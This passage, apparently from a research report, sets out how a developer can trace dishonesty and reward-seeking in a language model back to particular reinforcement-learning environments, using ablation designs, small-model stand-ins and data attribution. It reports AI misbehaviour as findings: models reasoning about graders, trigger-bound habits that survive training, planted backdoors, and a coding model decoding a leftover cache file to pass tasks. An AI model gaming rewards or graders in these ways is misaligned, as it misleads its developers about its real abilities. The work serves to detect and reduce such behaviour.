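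*Beam Model Technical Report* supports this picture with results from real training. A behavior's frequency after supervised fine-tuning helped to predict its frequency after reinforcement learning, but some behaviors changed dramatically. Including how much the behavior helped to earn reward made the predictions more accurate. The developers fitted the constant in their equation to a single run and compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 runs.

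Earlier training can tie a habit to a trigger. If the trigger never appears in the reinforcement learning tasks, the model's attempts may never show the habit. Training would then have nothing to act on, as in the toy system of Soubki and colleagues, and the habit could survive unnoticed. If a new environment contains the trigger and rewards the habit, training would strengthen it, and an ablation would measure the increase as an effect of the environment. That result would be correct for this starting model, but the same environment might do nothing to a model without the habit.

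Later training can also erase the effects of earlier training, as it tended to do when OpenAI trained models on stories about badly behaved AIs. A developer that changes its pretraining or fine-tuning data therefore needs to retest any environment it tested on an earlier starting model.

### Variety and reward-seeking

Some effects come from the mixture as a whole. For example, NVIDIA got stable gains from training on 21 environments together, and the stability didn't come from any particular environment. Training on a variety of environments might also encourage reward-seeking.

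*Physics of RL* explains why with a toy model. In each attempt, the model either reasons about the grader (reward-seeking) or works directly on the task. Each approach has a success rate that improves with use, and training makes the more successful approach more common. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become the more common approach if it starts with a higher success rate or improves faster. With more environments, practicing an approach in one can also improve it in the others. Reasoning about what a grader rewards might help in almost every environment, while learning a technique for selling cars doesn't help with debugging.

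A small calculation shows how this works when the total amount of training is fixed. Suppose N environments share one unit of training equally. Practice in an environment counts in full there and counts for a fraction c in each of the others. The amount of practice that counts in any one environment is

practice = (1 + c(N − 1)) / N

Let c be 0.1 for reward-seeking and 0.01 for task-specific tricks:

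| Environments | Practice in reward-seeking | Practice in task-specific tricks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.280 | 0.208 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 0.145 | 0.060 | 2.44 |
| 39 | 0.123 | 0.035 | 3.48 |
| 40 | 0.123 | 0.035 | 3.53 |

Reward-seeking and strategies specific to one environment both get less practice as the number of environments grows, but reward-seeking loses much less. Apollo Research similarly predicts from its Trait Selection Decomposition framework that, at fixed compute, more varied training should favor strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

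Removing any single environment would not reveal such an effect. Going from 40 environments to 39 changes the ratio from 3.53 to 3.48, which is far too little to detect. All 40 leave-one-out effects could be close to zero even if the variety of the mixture had made the model much more inclined to think about graders.

The prediction rests on assumptions that may be wrong. In the simulations for *Physics of RL*, variety favored reward-seeking if reward-seeking helped on average and carried over between environments at least as well as direct skills did. The toy model also treats the two approaches as separate, so getting better at the task doesn't help a model that is reasoning about the grader. In reality, a model that knows what the grader rewards usually still has to do the task. One commenter objects that if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill in this way, it might not be worth the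 extra effort.

The same commenter points out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, also carries over between environments. Variety should therefore also favor the general reasoning skills that developers want, so the prediction is not a good argument for training on fewer kinds of task. Neither the o3 experiment nor vigji's attempted replication tests the prediction directly, because neither varied the number of environments while keeping everything else the same.

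A developer could train models on 5, 20 and 40 environments with equal compute and measure the grader gap in each. The comparison should include several randomly chosen sets of five and of twenty. With only one set of five, a small gap might be due to the particular environments in it.

### Why interactions are expensive to measure

Forty environments form 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2) and 9,880 groups of three. If none of the pairs interacted, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 39 false positives.

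Each interaction is also harder to measure than the effect of one environment. Suppose the developer trains r models on each of the four mixtures needed for sales and fundraising. The main effect of sales is the average of its effects with and without fundraising:

main effect = ½[T(both) − T(fundraising only)] + ½[T(sales only) − T(neither)]

If the trait rate has a standard deviation of s between runs, the average over r runs of each mixture has a variance of s²/r. The main effect weights each of the four averages by ½ or −½, so its variance is 4 × ¼ × s²/r = s²/r. The interaction weights them by 1 or −1, so its variance is 4s²/r and its standard error is twice that of the main effect.

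Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs. With s = 1.5 percentage points and 80% power, detecting a main effect of 2 points takes about 18 runs in total, and detecting an interaction of 2 points takes about 71. An interaction of 1 point takes about 280. In designs that vary many environments at once, each run provides evidence about many pairs, but the interaction estimates are still less precise than the main-effect estimates.

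### When effects add up

The developer can't measure every interaction well, so they have to make some assumption about them. The simplest is additivity, the assumption that all interactions are zero. This is accurate for one very small training step but becomes less accurate as the weights change.

Additivity is thus most reasonable for environments that have small shares of the mixture, have small effects, and teach unrelated skills. It is doubtful for environments that reward the same habit, have graders with the same flaw, or resemble each other except for a possible trigger. It can also fail near a threshold, such as the one in the hint experiment. Two environments might each leave the model just short of the point where copying hints becomes worthwhile, but together push it past that point.

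Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. Suppose two environments each double the odds of a false note, which are the number of cases with a false note divided by the number without one:

| Rate with neither environment | With one | With both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 17.4% | +3.3 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 80.0% | −3.3 points |

Neither row shows an interaction on a log-odds scale, because the odds double each time. Percentage points are the right unit for deciding how much harm an environment does. But before looking for a special relationship between two environments, the developer should check whether the interaction disappears on the log-odds scale.

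A developer can use little compute to check whether the other environments change the sales environment's effect, by comparing its add-one effect in a small base mixture with its leave-one-out effect in the full mixture. With five base environments at 100 updates each, a run takes 500 updates without sales and 600 with it. Nine runs of each kind take 9,900 updates, or about two and a half full training runs. If the developer already has nine full-mixture runs with sales and nine without, and s is 1.5 points throughout, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 1 point. That is precise enough to detect a 5-point difference, as in both worked cases, but not a 1-point difference. The shorter training might also change the effect, so a developer who finds a large difference would need to follow up with runs of equal length.

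If sales, fundraising and advertising could each teach exaggeration, the developer can also do one more set of runs without any of the three to measure their combined effect. A drop in false notes much larger than the sum of the three leave-one-out effects suggests that the environments are redundant. If the rate stays the same, the group as a whole is probably not adding false notes, though one of the three could still be harmful if another was offsetting its effect.

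## What it costs to test every environment, and how to use fewer runs

To test all 40 environments separately, the developer would have to train without each of them in turn. Nine runs per arm can detect a 2-point effect if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. Nine runs with the full mixture can serve as the baseline for every comparison, so the total is:

runs = 9 + 40 × 9 = 369

total cost = runs × (training cost per run + testing cost per run)

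Testing a model usually takes less compute than training it. If a run has 4,000 updates with 1,000 episodes each, the model goes through 4 million episodes in training. Testing 20 traits with 2,500 cases each adds 50,000 responses, about 1% of that number.

The developer could save compute by branching late. If each run repeats only the last 10% of training, 369 runs cost as much as about 37 full ones. But nine runs per arm may then be too few, because the last tenth of the sales training probably has a smaller effect than all of it. Suppose that the effect and the variance between runs both build up evenly. The effect in the last tenth is then 0.2 points and the variance is a tenth of 1.5², so the developer needs

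2 × 2.8² × 0.225 / 0.2² ≈ 88 runs per arm

These 88 short runs use about as much compute as nine full ones, so branching has saved none. It does save compute if the environment's effect appears quickly, or if the developer gives the environment a larger share of the training in the branch. With four times the share and a proportionally larger effect, six short runs per arm would be enough.

### What one run costs

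Published figures for reinforcement learning range from a few hundred GPU-hours to more than 100,000. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours for a run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that preference training and reinforcement learning together took about 10,000 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 and 97,000 for the 32-billion one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives a figure of 100,000 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, another reasoning model.

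Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At $2.50, testing all 40 environments with full-length runs would cost:

| Training run | GPU-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of 369 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small run on an 8-billion model | 288 | $720 | $270,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | 10,000 | $25,000 | $9.3 million |
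| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version | 97,000 | $240,000 | $89 million |

The last row comes to about 36 million GPU-hours, more than four times what the Olmo team used for all the training and experiments behind Olmo 3. Those hours would cost well over half of the $141 million that, according to Denain and Wu, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so it could more easily afford the tests, but its training runs are presumably larger too.

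Morrison and colleagues found that 91% to 93% of the compute for reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 went to development, including failed runs and tests of different settings. That is roughly 10 to 13 times the compute of the final runs. Even the reduced version of the plan, which needs as much compute as 37 full runs, would use about three times as much as that development did.

Researchers often shorten their ablation runs. The main run for *RubricEM* (2026) took 10,368 GPU-hours, while each ablation used 16 GPUs for about a week, or roughly 2,700 GPU-hours. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, each leave-one-out run took 16,000 GPU-hours, compared with 100,000 for the longest run. Those ablations tested a handful of changes to a training recipe, though. A developer with 40 environments also has to reduce the number of runs.

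### Varying many environments at once

A run that leaves out half of the environments can provide information about all of them if the developer chooses the halves carefully, while a leave-one-out run provides information about only one. The smallest example has three environments and four runs. In this invented case, the rate of false notes starts at 5%. The sales environment adds 2 percentage points, debugging adds nothing, and an honesty environment subtracts 1.

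| Run | Sales | Debugging | Honesty | Rate of false notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | in | in | 6% |
| 2 | in | out | out | 7% |
| 3 | out | in | out | 5% |
| 4 | out | out | in | 4% |

The two runs with sales average 6.5% and the two without it average 4.5%, which gives the correct effect of 2 points. Debugging and honesty don't distort the comparison, because each is in one run with sales and one without. The same four runs give the correct effects for the other two environments.

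In 1946, the statisticians Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs of this kind for larger numbers of factors. Their 44-run design can handle up to 43 factors. Each of the 40 environments is in 22 of the runs. Any two environments are both present in 11 runs and both absent in 11, and only one of them is present in the other 22. To estimate an environment's effect, the developer takes the average trait rate of the 22 runs with it and subtracts the average for the 22 runs without it.

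Every run thus counts toward all 40 estimates. With s = 1.5, each estimate has a standard error of 0.45 points, compared with 0.71 for nine runs per arm. The design can therefore detect effects of about 1.3 points with 80% power. Separate comparisons with that precision would take 22 × 41 = 902 runs. The developer can use the design's three spare columns to estimate the noise, but only roughly. Repeating the full mixture a few times would give a better estimate.

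Using fewer runs in this way relies on the assumption that interactions between environments are small. Suppose we replace debugging and honesty in the small example with the confident progress reports and impossible tasks from the previous section, which add 5 points together and nothing separately. Suppose also that sales has no effect. Run 1 then has a rate of 10% and the others 5%, so sales appears to add 2.5 points, when the increase actually comes from the interaction between the other two environments.

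In the 44-run design, an interaction affects more of the estimates, but each by less. A 5-point interaction between two environments shifts the estimates for most of the others by about 0.2 points, and for about a quarter of them by 0.7 points. But 40 environments form 780 pairs. If their interactions were random with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the combined error in each estimate would typically be about 0.6 points, more than the error from variation between runs.

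The developer can remove this error by adding 44 mirror-image runs, each containing exactly the environments that one of the original runs left out. If an interaction between two environments raises the estimate for a third in the original runs, it lowers that estimate by the same amount in the mirror-image runs, so the two effects cancel. The standard error falls to 0.32 points, and the total of 88 runs is still less than a quarter of 369.

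Even with mirror-image runs, the design measures an environment's average effect when about half of the others are present, which can differ from its effect in the full mixture. For the progress reports, the average effect is 2.5 points, but removing them from the full mixture would lower the rate by 5. With the same small random interactions as before, the two effects would typically differ by about 0.9 points.

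Training on half-mixtures can also reveal redundant environments that a leave-one-out test would probably miss. Sales and fundraising each teach exaggeration, so removing either one from the full mixture changes the exaggeration rate by only 1 point. In half-mixtures, where the other is often absent, each shows an effect of 3.5 points.

The developer also has to fill the half of every run left empty by the removed environments. Giving the remaining environments more training roughly doubles their shares, which makes their effects easier to detect, but those effects may differ from the effects at a 2.5% share. Adding a filler environment keeps the shares the same, but filler then makes up about half of the training.

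### Dropping environments in blocks

The developer can also save runs by testing groups of environments first. The economist Robert Dorfman proposed this method for blood tests in 1943. A lab pools samples from several people and tests them individually only if the pool is positive. The developer could divide the 40 environments into eight blocks of five and leave out one block at a time, which takes 9 + 8 × 9 = 81 runs. If one block turns out to be harmful, testing its five environments individually takes another 45 runs, for a total of 126.

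The best block size depends on how many blocks are harmful. With g environments per block and d harmful blocks, the number of comparisons is

40/g + g × d

With 40 environments, block testing takes the fewest comparisons when the block size g is about √(40/d), where d is the number of blocks containing a harmful environment. If there is one such block, the best size is six or seven. If ten harmful environments are in different blocks, even blocks of two would require 20 + 20 = 40 comparisons, so block testing would save nothing.

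The effects of environments in the same block can cancel out, so the developer should keep environments meant to improve honesty out of blocks that might damage it. Sales, fundraising and advertising environments belong together because they may be redundant.

To split such a block, it is better to start from the mixture without it and add each environment back on its own, because removing redundant environments one at a time may show no effect. Tested this way, sales and fundraising would each show their add-one effect of 6 points.

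### Regression on random subsets

The developer can also choose the mixtures at random and let a regression work out the effects. Let x₁ to x₄₀ be 1 for environments that are in a run and 0 for those that are not. The regression finds the coefficients b that best fit the measured trait rates:

T ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₀x₄₀

Each coefficient estimates how much its environment adds. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to image classifiers, including or leaving out individual training images. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, they trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data. For each test image, they fitted a regression that predicted how strongly a model would favor the correct label from which training images were included. They added a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero because they assumed that only a few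 training images matter for any one prediction.

The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average results of training on new random subsets. They also helped to predict the effects of deliberate removals, a harder test because those subsets were not random. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images made models give the wrong answer.

This is encouraging for additive models, since training a neural network is far from a simple sum. But each of those classifiers took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, and a developer can't train 300,000 language models. Testing 40 environments does take far fewer runs than testing 50,000 images. The results also concern individual predictions about images, and a trait such as honesty may depend more on interactions between environments.

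Random subsets are less efficient than a balanced design. With 88 runs, each on a random half of the environments, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 0.44 points instead of 0.32, and matching the balanced design would take about 130 runs. But random subsets let the developer stop at any time, add environments later and reuse runs from other experiments, as long as those runs differ only in their mixtures. The developer can also hold out ten runs to check the regression's predictions. If the predictions are poor, interactions or noise are probably too large for the simple sum to work well.

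Subsets with 90% of the environments are closer to the full mixture than subsets with half of them, but each environment is then absent from only a tenth of the runs, so the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many runs. Ilyas and colleagues tried subsets of 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%, and found that the most useful size varied with the setting.

Two of their other choices also work well for testing environments. They used the same trained models for all the test images, just as a developer can test each model for 20 traits. They also measured how strongly a model favored the right answer instead of whether it was right, which has the same advantage as grading honesty from 0 to 100.

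### Small models as stand-ins

All of these designs take much less compute if the developer can run them on a smaller model. At 288 GPU-hours each, 88 small runs take about 25,000 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of the compute used to post-train one Olmo 3 32B reasoning model. The small runs need to show which environments raise the trait rate and which lower it, and to rank the worst ones near the top, but they don't need to measure the size of each effect accurately.

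The best evidence that data affects small and large models alike comes from pretraining. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten different datasets and measured how well each model predicted test text. The datasets that were good for a 57-million-parameter model were generally also good for a 760-million-parameter model, although the small model took 175 times less compute. This held even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing.

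The smallest models, which had 1/370 as much compute as the largest, were unreliable on two of the six test sets, both of which test question answering. When the researchers used small models to choose training data, the benefit of the chosen data began to fall once the small model had about a quarter of the large model's compute. Even the 760-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards.

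Results from small models are a less reliable guide to a large model's traits than to its ability to predict text, because a small model may be unable to do what the environment rewards. In experiments by Eshuijs et al., larger models exploited vulnerable users less in one environment and more in another, so a developer who ranked the two environments using a small model could get the order wrong for a large one. Similarly, in the colleague scenario used by Golechha et al., the documents about reward hacking seemed to matter only for the smaller Olmo model.

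Other effects keep their direction from one model to another. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, describes a harmful behavior that OLMo 2 learned during preference training and that was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, the side effects of fine-tuning in one model predicted those in another better than any theory did. So a small model is useful for deciding what to test first, but finding no problem in it is weak evidence that a large model is safe.

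The developer can check a stand-in by measuring some environments at both sizes and calculating the correlation between the two sets of effects. Noise makes this correlation too low. Suppose the true effects are identical at both sizes and have a variance of 0.25 across environments, while each measurement has an error variance of 0.5, as with nine runs per arm. The expected correlation is then only

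0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33

A developer who saw a correlation of 0.33 might abandon a perfect stand-in. With the 88-run design at both sizes, the error variance is about 0.1 and the expected correlation rises to about 0.7.

Short runs on the full-size model are another kind of stand-in. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* shows that one can predict success on math problems from the early part of a run. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, in which R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the final success rate, C is the compute used so far, and C_mid and B describe when and how steeply the curve rises:

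R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. But that kind of curve only suits success that rises steadily toward a ceiling. A trait can rise and then fall, or jump once a shortcut starts to earn reward, so the developer would have to check that a trait follows a predictable path before extrapolating it.

### Tracing a behavior back to its training data

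Some methods look for the source of a behavior without a new training run for each candidate. They compare the behavior with the training data and rank each item by how much it seems to have contributed.

Xiao and Aranguri worked with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. After this training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if they came with an instruction about form, such as a limit of 50 words. The researchers traced the habit by comparing activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads text:

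1. Collect 150 requests that the model refused before the training and complied with afterwards.
2. Run both responses to each request through the earlier model, average the activations over each response, and subtract those for the refusal from those for the harmful answer.
3. Average these differences. The result is a direction inside the model that represents the new habit, which the researchers use as a probe.
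4. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtract the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one.
5. Rank the pairs by how closely their differences point in the direction of the probe.

In the pairs at the top of the list, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The researchers removed the top 30,000 pairs and trained the model again. On 120 requests taken from real conversations, harmful responses fell by 63%, with no loss on tests of math or instruction-following. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels of the top pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but math scores dropped slightly.

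The result most relevant to environments came from removing whole sources of data. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset. The researchers used the probe to identify the four that contributed most to the habit, and removing everything those four had written reduced harmful responses by 84%. A developer could similarly add up the scores of all the episodes from each environment and ablate the few environments with the highest totals.

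Ranking the data with the probe took about 12 GPU-hours, or $30. A gradient-based method cost $320, and having a language model judge every pair cost $500. Both alternatives reduced the habit less than the probe did at most removal sizes, but more when the researchers removed only a few pairs. *Concept Influence*, a study by the research group FAR.AI, also found that simple directions in a model's activations did about as well as more expensive methods, at less than a tenth of the cost.

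Gradient-based methods estimate how training on an item would change the behavior, which activations only suggest. For each item, they calculate the direction g in which it pushes the model's weights and take the dot product with h, the direction that makes the behavior more likely. This product, g·h, determines the effect of one small training step in the equation given earlier. Summing it over saved checkpoints estimates the item's total influence.

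The estimates can be poor. Khaddaj and colleagues used a gradient-based method to predict the results of training image classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet. The predictions had a correlation of at most about 0.21 with the actual results. Part of the shortfall comes from chance differences between training runs, which no method could predict. Calculating the influences on a model 1,000 times smaller only lowered the correlation to 0.19.

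Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a tool called TURF to explain odd behaviors of Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. TURF uses written descriptions of the data instead of activations or gradients. First, a language model writes ten short phrases about each training prompt and ten about each response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Given a bad response, TURF picks out the phrases that describe what is wrong with it and finds the 1,000 training responses that best match them. It then counts which features are most common among the prompts for those responses.

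For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answered with code when a question merely used elaborate language. The prompt used such language in 831 of the 1,000 matching training examples. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in one coding dataset. A developer could use the same kind of count to compare environments. If the sales environment supplies 2.5% of all episodes but 30% of those that resemble a false note, it is worth ablating.

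Matching text can only suggest a cause, so Murray and colleagues also retrained Tülu 3 with different data. About 250 of its training examples rejected false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. These examples had taught the model to also deny a true claim, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing them made the model reject fewer true claims, and so did adding examples that confirmed true claims. Leaving out a larger dataset that taught the model to push back against users had the same effect, so the 250 examples were not the only source.

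### When the model writes its own training data

Most tests of these methods used preference data or supervised fine-tuning, often with a planted cause. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), for example, uses planted harmful examples, backdoors and false facts because nobody knows the true source of a behavior in ordinary training data. Engels and Nanda's search for the source of Gemini's habits shows that natural causes can be harder to remove than planted ones.

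Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because the model generates its training data during training. Without a given episode, the model would have been slightly different afterwards and would have made different attempts, including in other environments. Deleting the episode from the record therefore doesn't show how training would have gone without it.

An episode can also teach the opposite of what it contains. If the model invents a rival bidder and still loses the sale, training makes that lie less likely. A method that only looks for episodes resembling the bad behavior would count this one against the sales environment. It should instead compare attempts at the same task and ask whether the ones with more of the trait earned more reward:

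screening score = average of (reward − group average reward) × (trait score − group average trait score)

Suppose four attempts at one sale have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a judge scores their dishonesty as 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The screening score is 0.075, which is positive because the successful attempts were more dishonest. This score is a rough version of the covariance in the Price equation, with reward used in place of the change in probability. It can therefore show what an environment favors, but not whether the dishonesty will spread beyond selling.

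Nautiyal shows how easily a gradient method can appear to work in reinforcement learning. The planted bonus made rewards within a group unequal, and unequal rewards produce updates, so the largest updates tended to come from steps that included bonus episodes. The methods could find the steps in which the model had learned something, but within the part of training with the bonus, they did no better than chance at finding the episodes responsible.

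When he calculated the gradient of each attempt separately, he found another confounder. By the time of the analysis, the model had learned the nonsense response so well that it assigned very high probability to text containing that response. In one comparison of 882 pairs of attempts, picking the more probable text identified the one with the nonsense response 72% of the time, compared with 67% for a standard gradient method. After he corrected for this, the results still varied from one training run to the next, and even between two sets of attempts by the same model.

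The gradient of the nonsense word alone, rather than of the whole response, did point toward the planted behavior in all three runs. This worked only if Nautiyal defined the behavior using real responses that contained the word. When he put the word at the start of an artificial reply, the signal vanished or reversed. A developer tracing false notes should probably look at the false sentence in its original context, not at an episode with thousands of other words. That requires saving the text of episodes. Nautiyal's logs didn't contain it, so he had to analyze new attempts instead of the ones the model had trained on.

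*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes another use of influence scores in reinforcement learning, which is to filter out episodes with faulty reasoning during training. If the filter improved the model's reasoning, it would be worth using, but that would not show that the scores can identify the source of a trait like dishonesty.

### A staged procedure

The developer can combine these methods, using the ones that need little compute on all 40 environments and the ones that need a lot on only a few. The compute estimates below count one full run as 97,000 GPU-hours, the figure for Olmo 3 32B.

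| Stage | Training runs | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen the training records | none | under 0.1 |
| 2. Test all environments on a small model | 88 small | 0.3 |
| 3. Drop the suspects together | 18 full | 18 |
| 4. Put five suspects back one at a time | 45 full | 45 |
| 5. Repeat the deciding comparison | 18 full | 18 |

In the first stage, a judge scores a sample of episodes from every environment for each trait, and the developer calculates the screening scores. At the price Xiao and Aranguri paid, judging 640,000 short episodes for one trait would cost about $850, though long episodes would cost considerably more. The developer can use monitoring programs to look for exploits at the same time. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that the company used such tools to catch its coding model decoding a leftover cache file to find the signature of a deleted function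 (the line that gives its name and inputs). Cursor had trained this model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous one, far too many for separate ablations.

The second stage is the 88-run design on a small model. The developer combines its results with the screening scores and picks about five suspect environments. Sales should be among them whatever the results, because the developer named it in advance. The threshold for suspicion should be low, because the later stages test only the environments picked here. If the first two stages catch 70% of harmful environments and the later ones confirm 80% of those, the whole procedure finds only 56%.

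The third stage compares nine runs of the full mixture with nine runs that lack all the suspects. If the rate of false notes hardly changes, the developer can stop after these 18 full runs. If the rate falls, the developer moves to the fourth stage and adds the suspects back to the reduced mixture one at a time, with nine runs for each, to find out which can cause the problem.

The fifth stage is for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as canceling a large contract or releasing a model with a known risk. The developer trains on the original mixture and on the mixture it plans to use, nine times each with new seeds, and bases the estimate on these runs alone. This avoids the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest effects in earlier stages. If all five stages are necessary, the total is about 81 full runs, or 22% of the number needed to test every environment separately.

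The procedure can miss an environment that harms only large models. For example, a small model may not notice that a buyer is inexperienced, and so never learn to exploit the buyer's inexperience. The large model's training records might still show this behavior, which is a reason to take the records from the large model and to keep an environment on the list if either screen flags it.

It can also miss a trait that nobody thought to score, or one that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger missing from the tests. It also wouldn't detect a tendency that comes from the variety of the mixture, such as a habit of thinking about graders. Nearly all of the 88 small runs contain about 20 environments, and the later stages compare mixtures of 35 to 40, so the habit could be equally strong in all of them.
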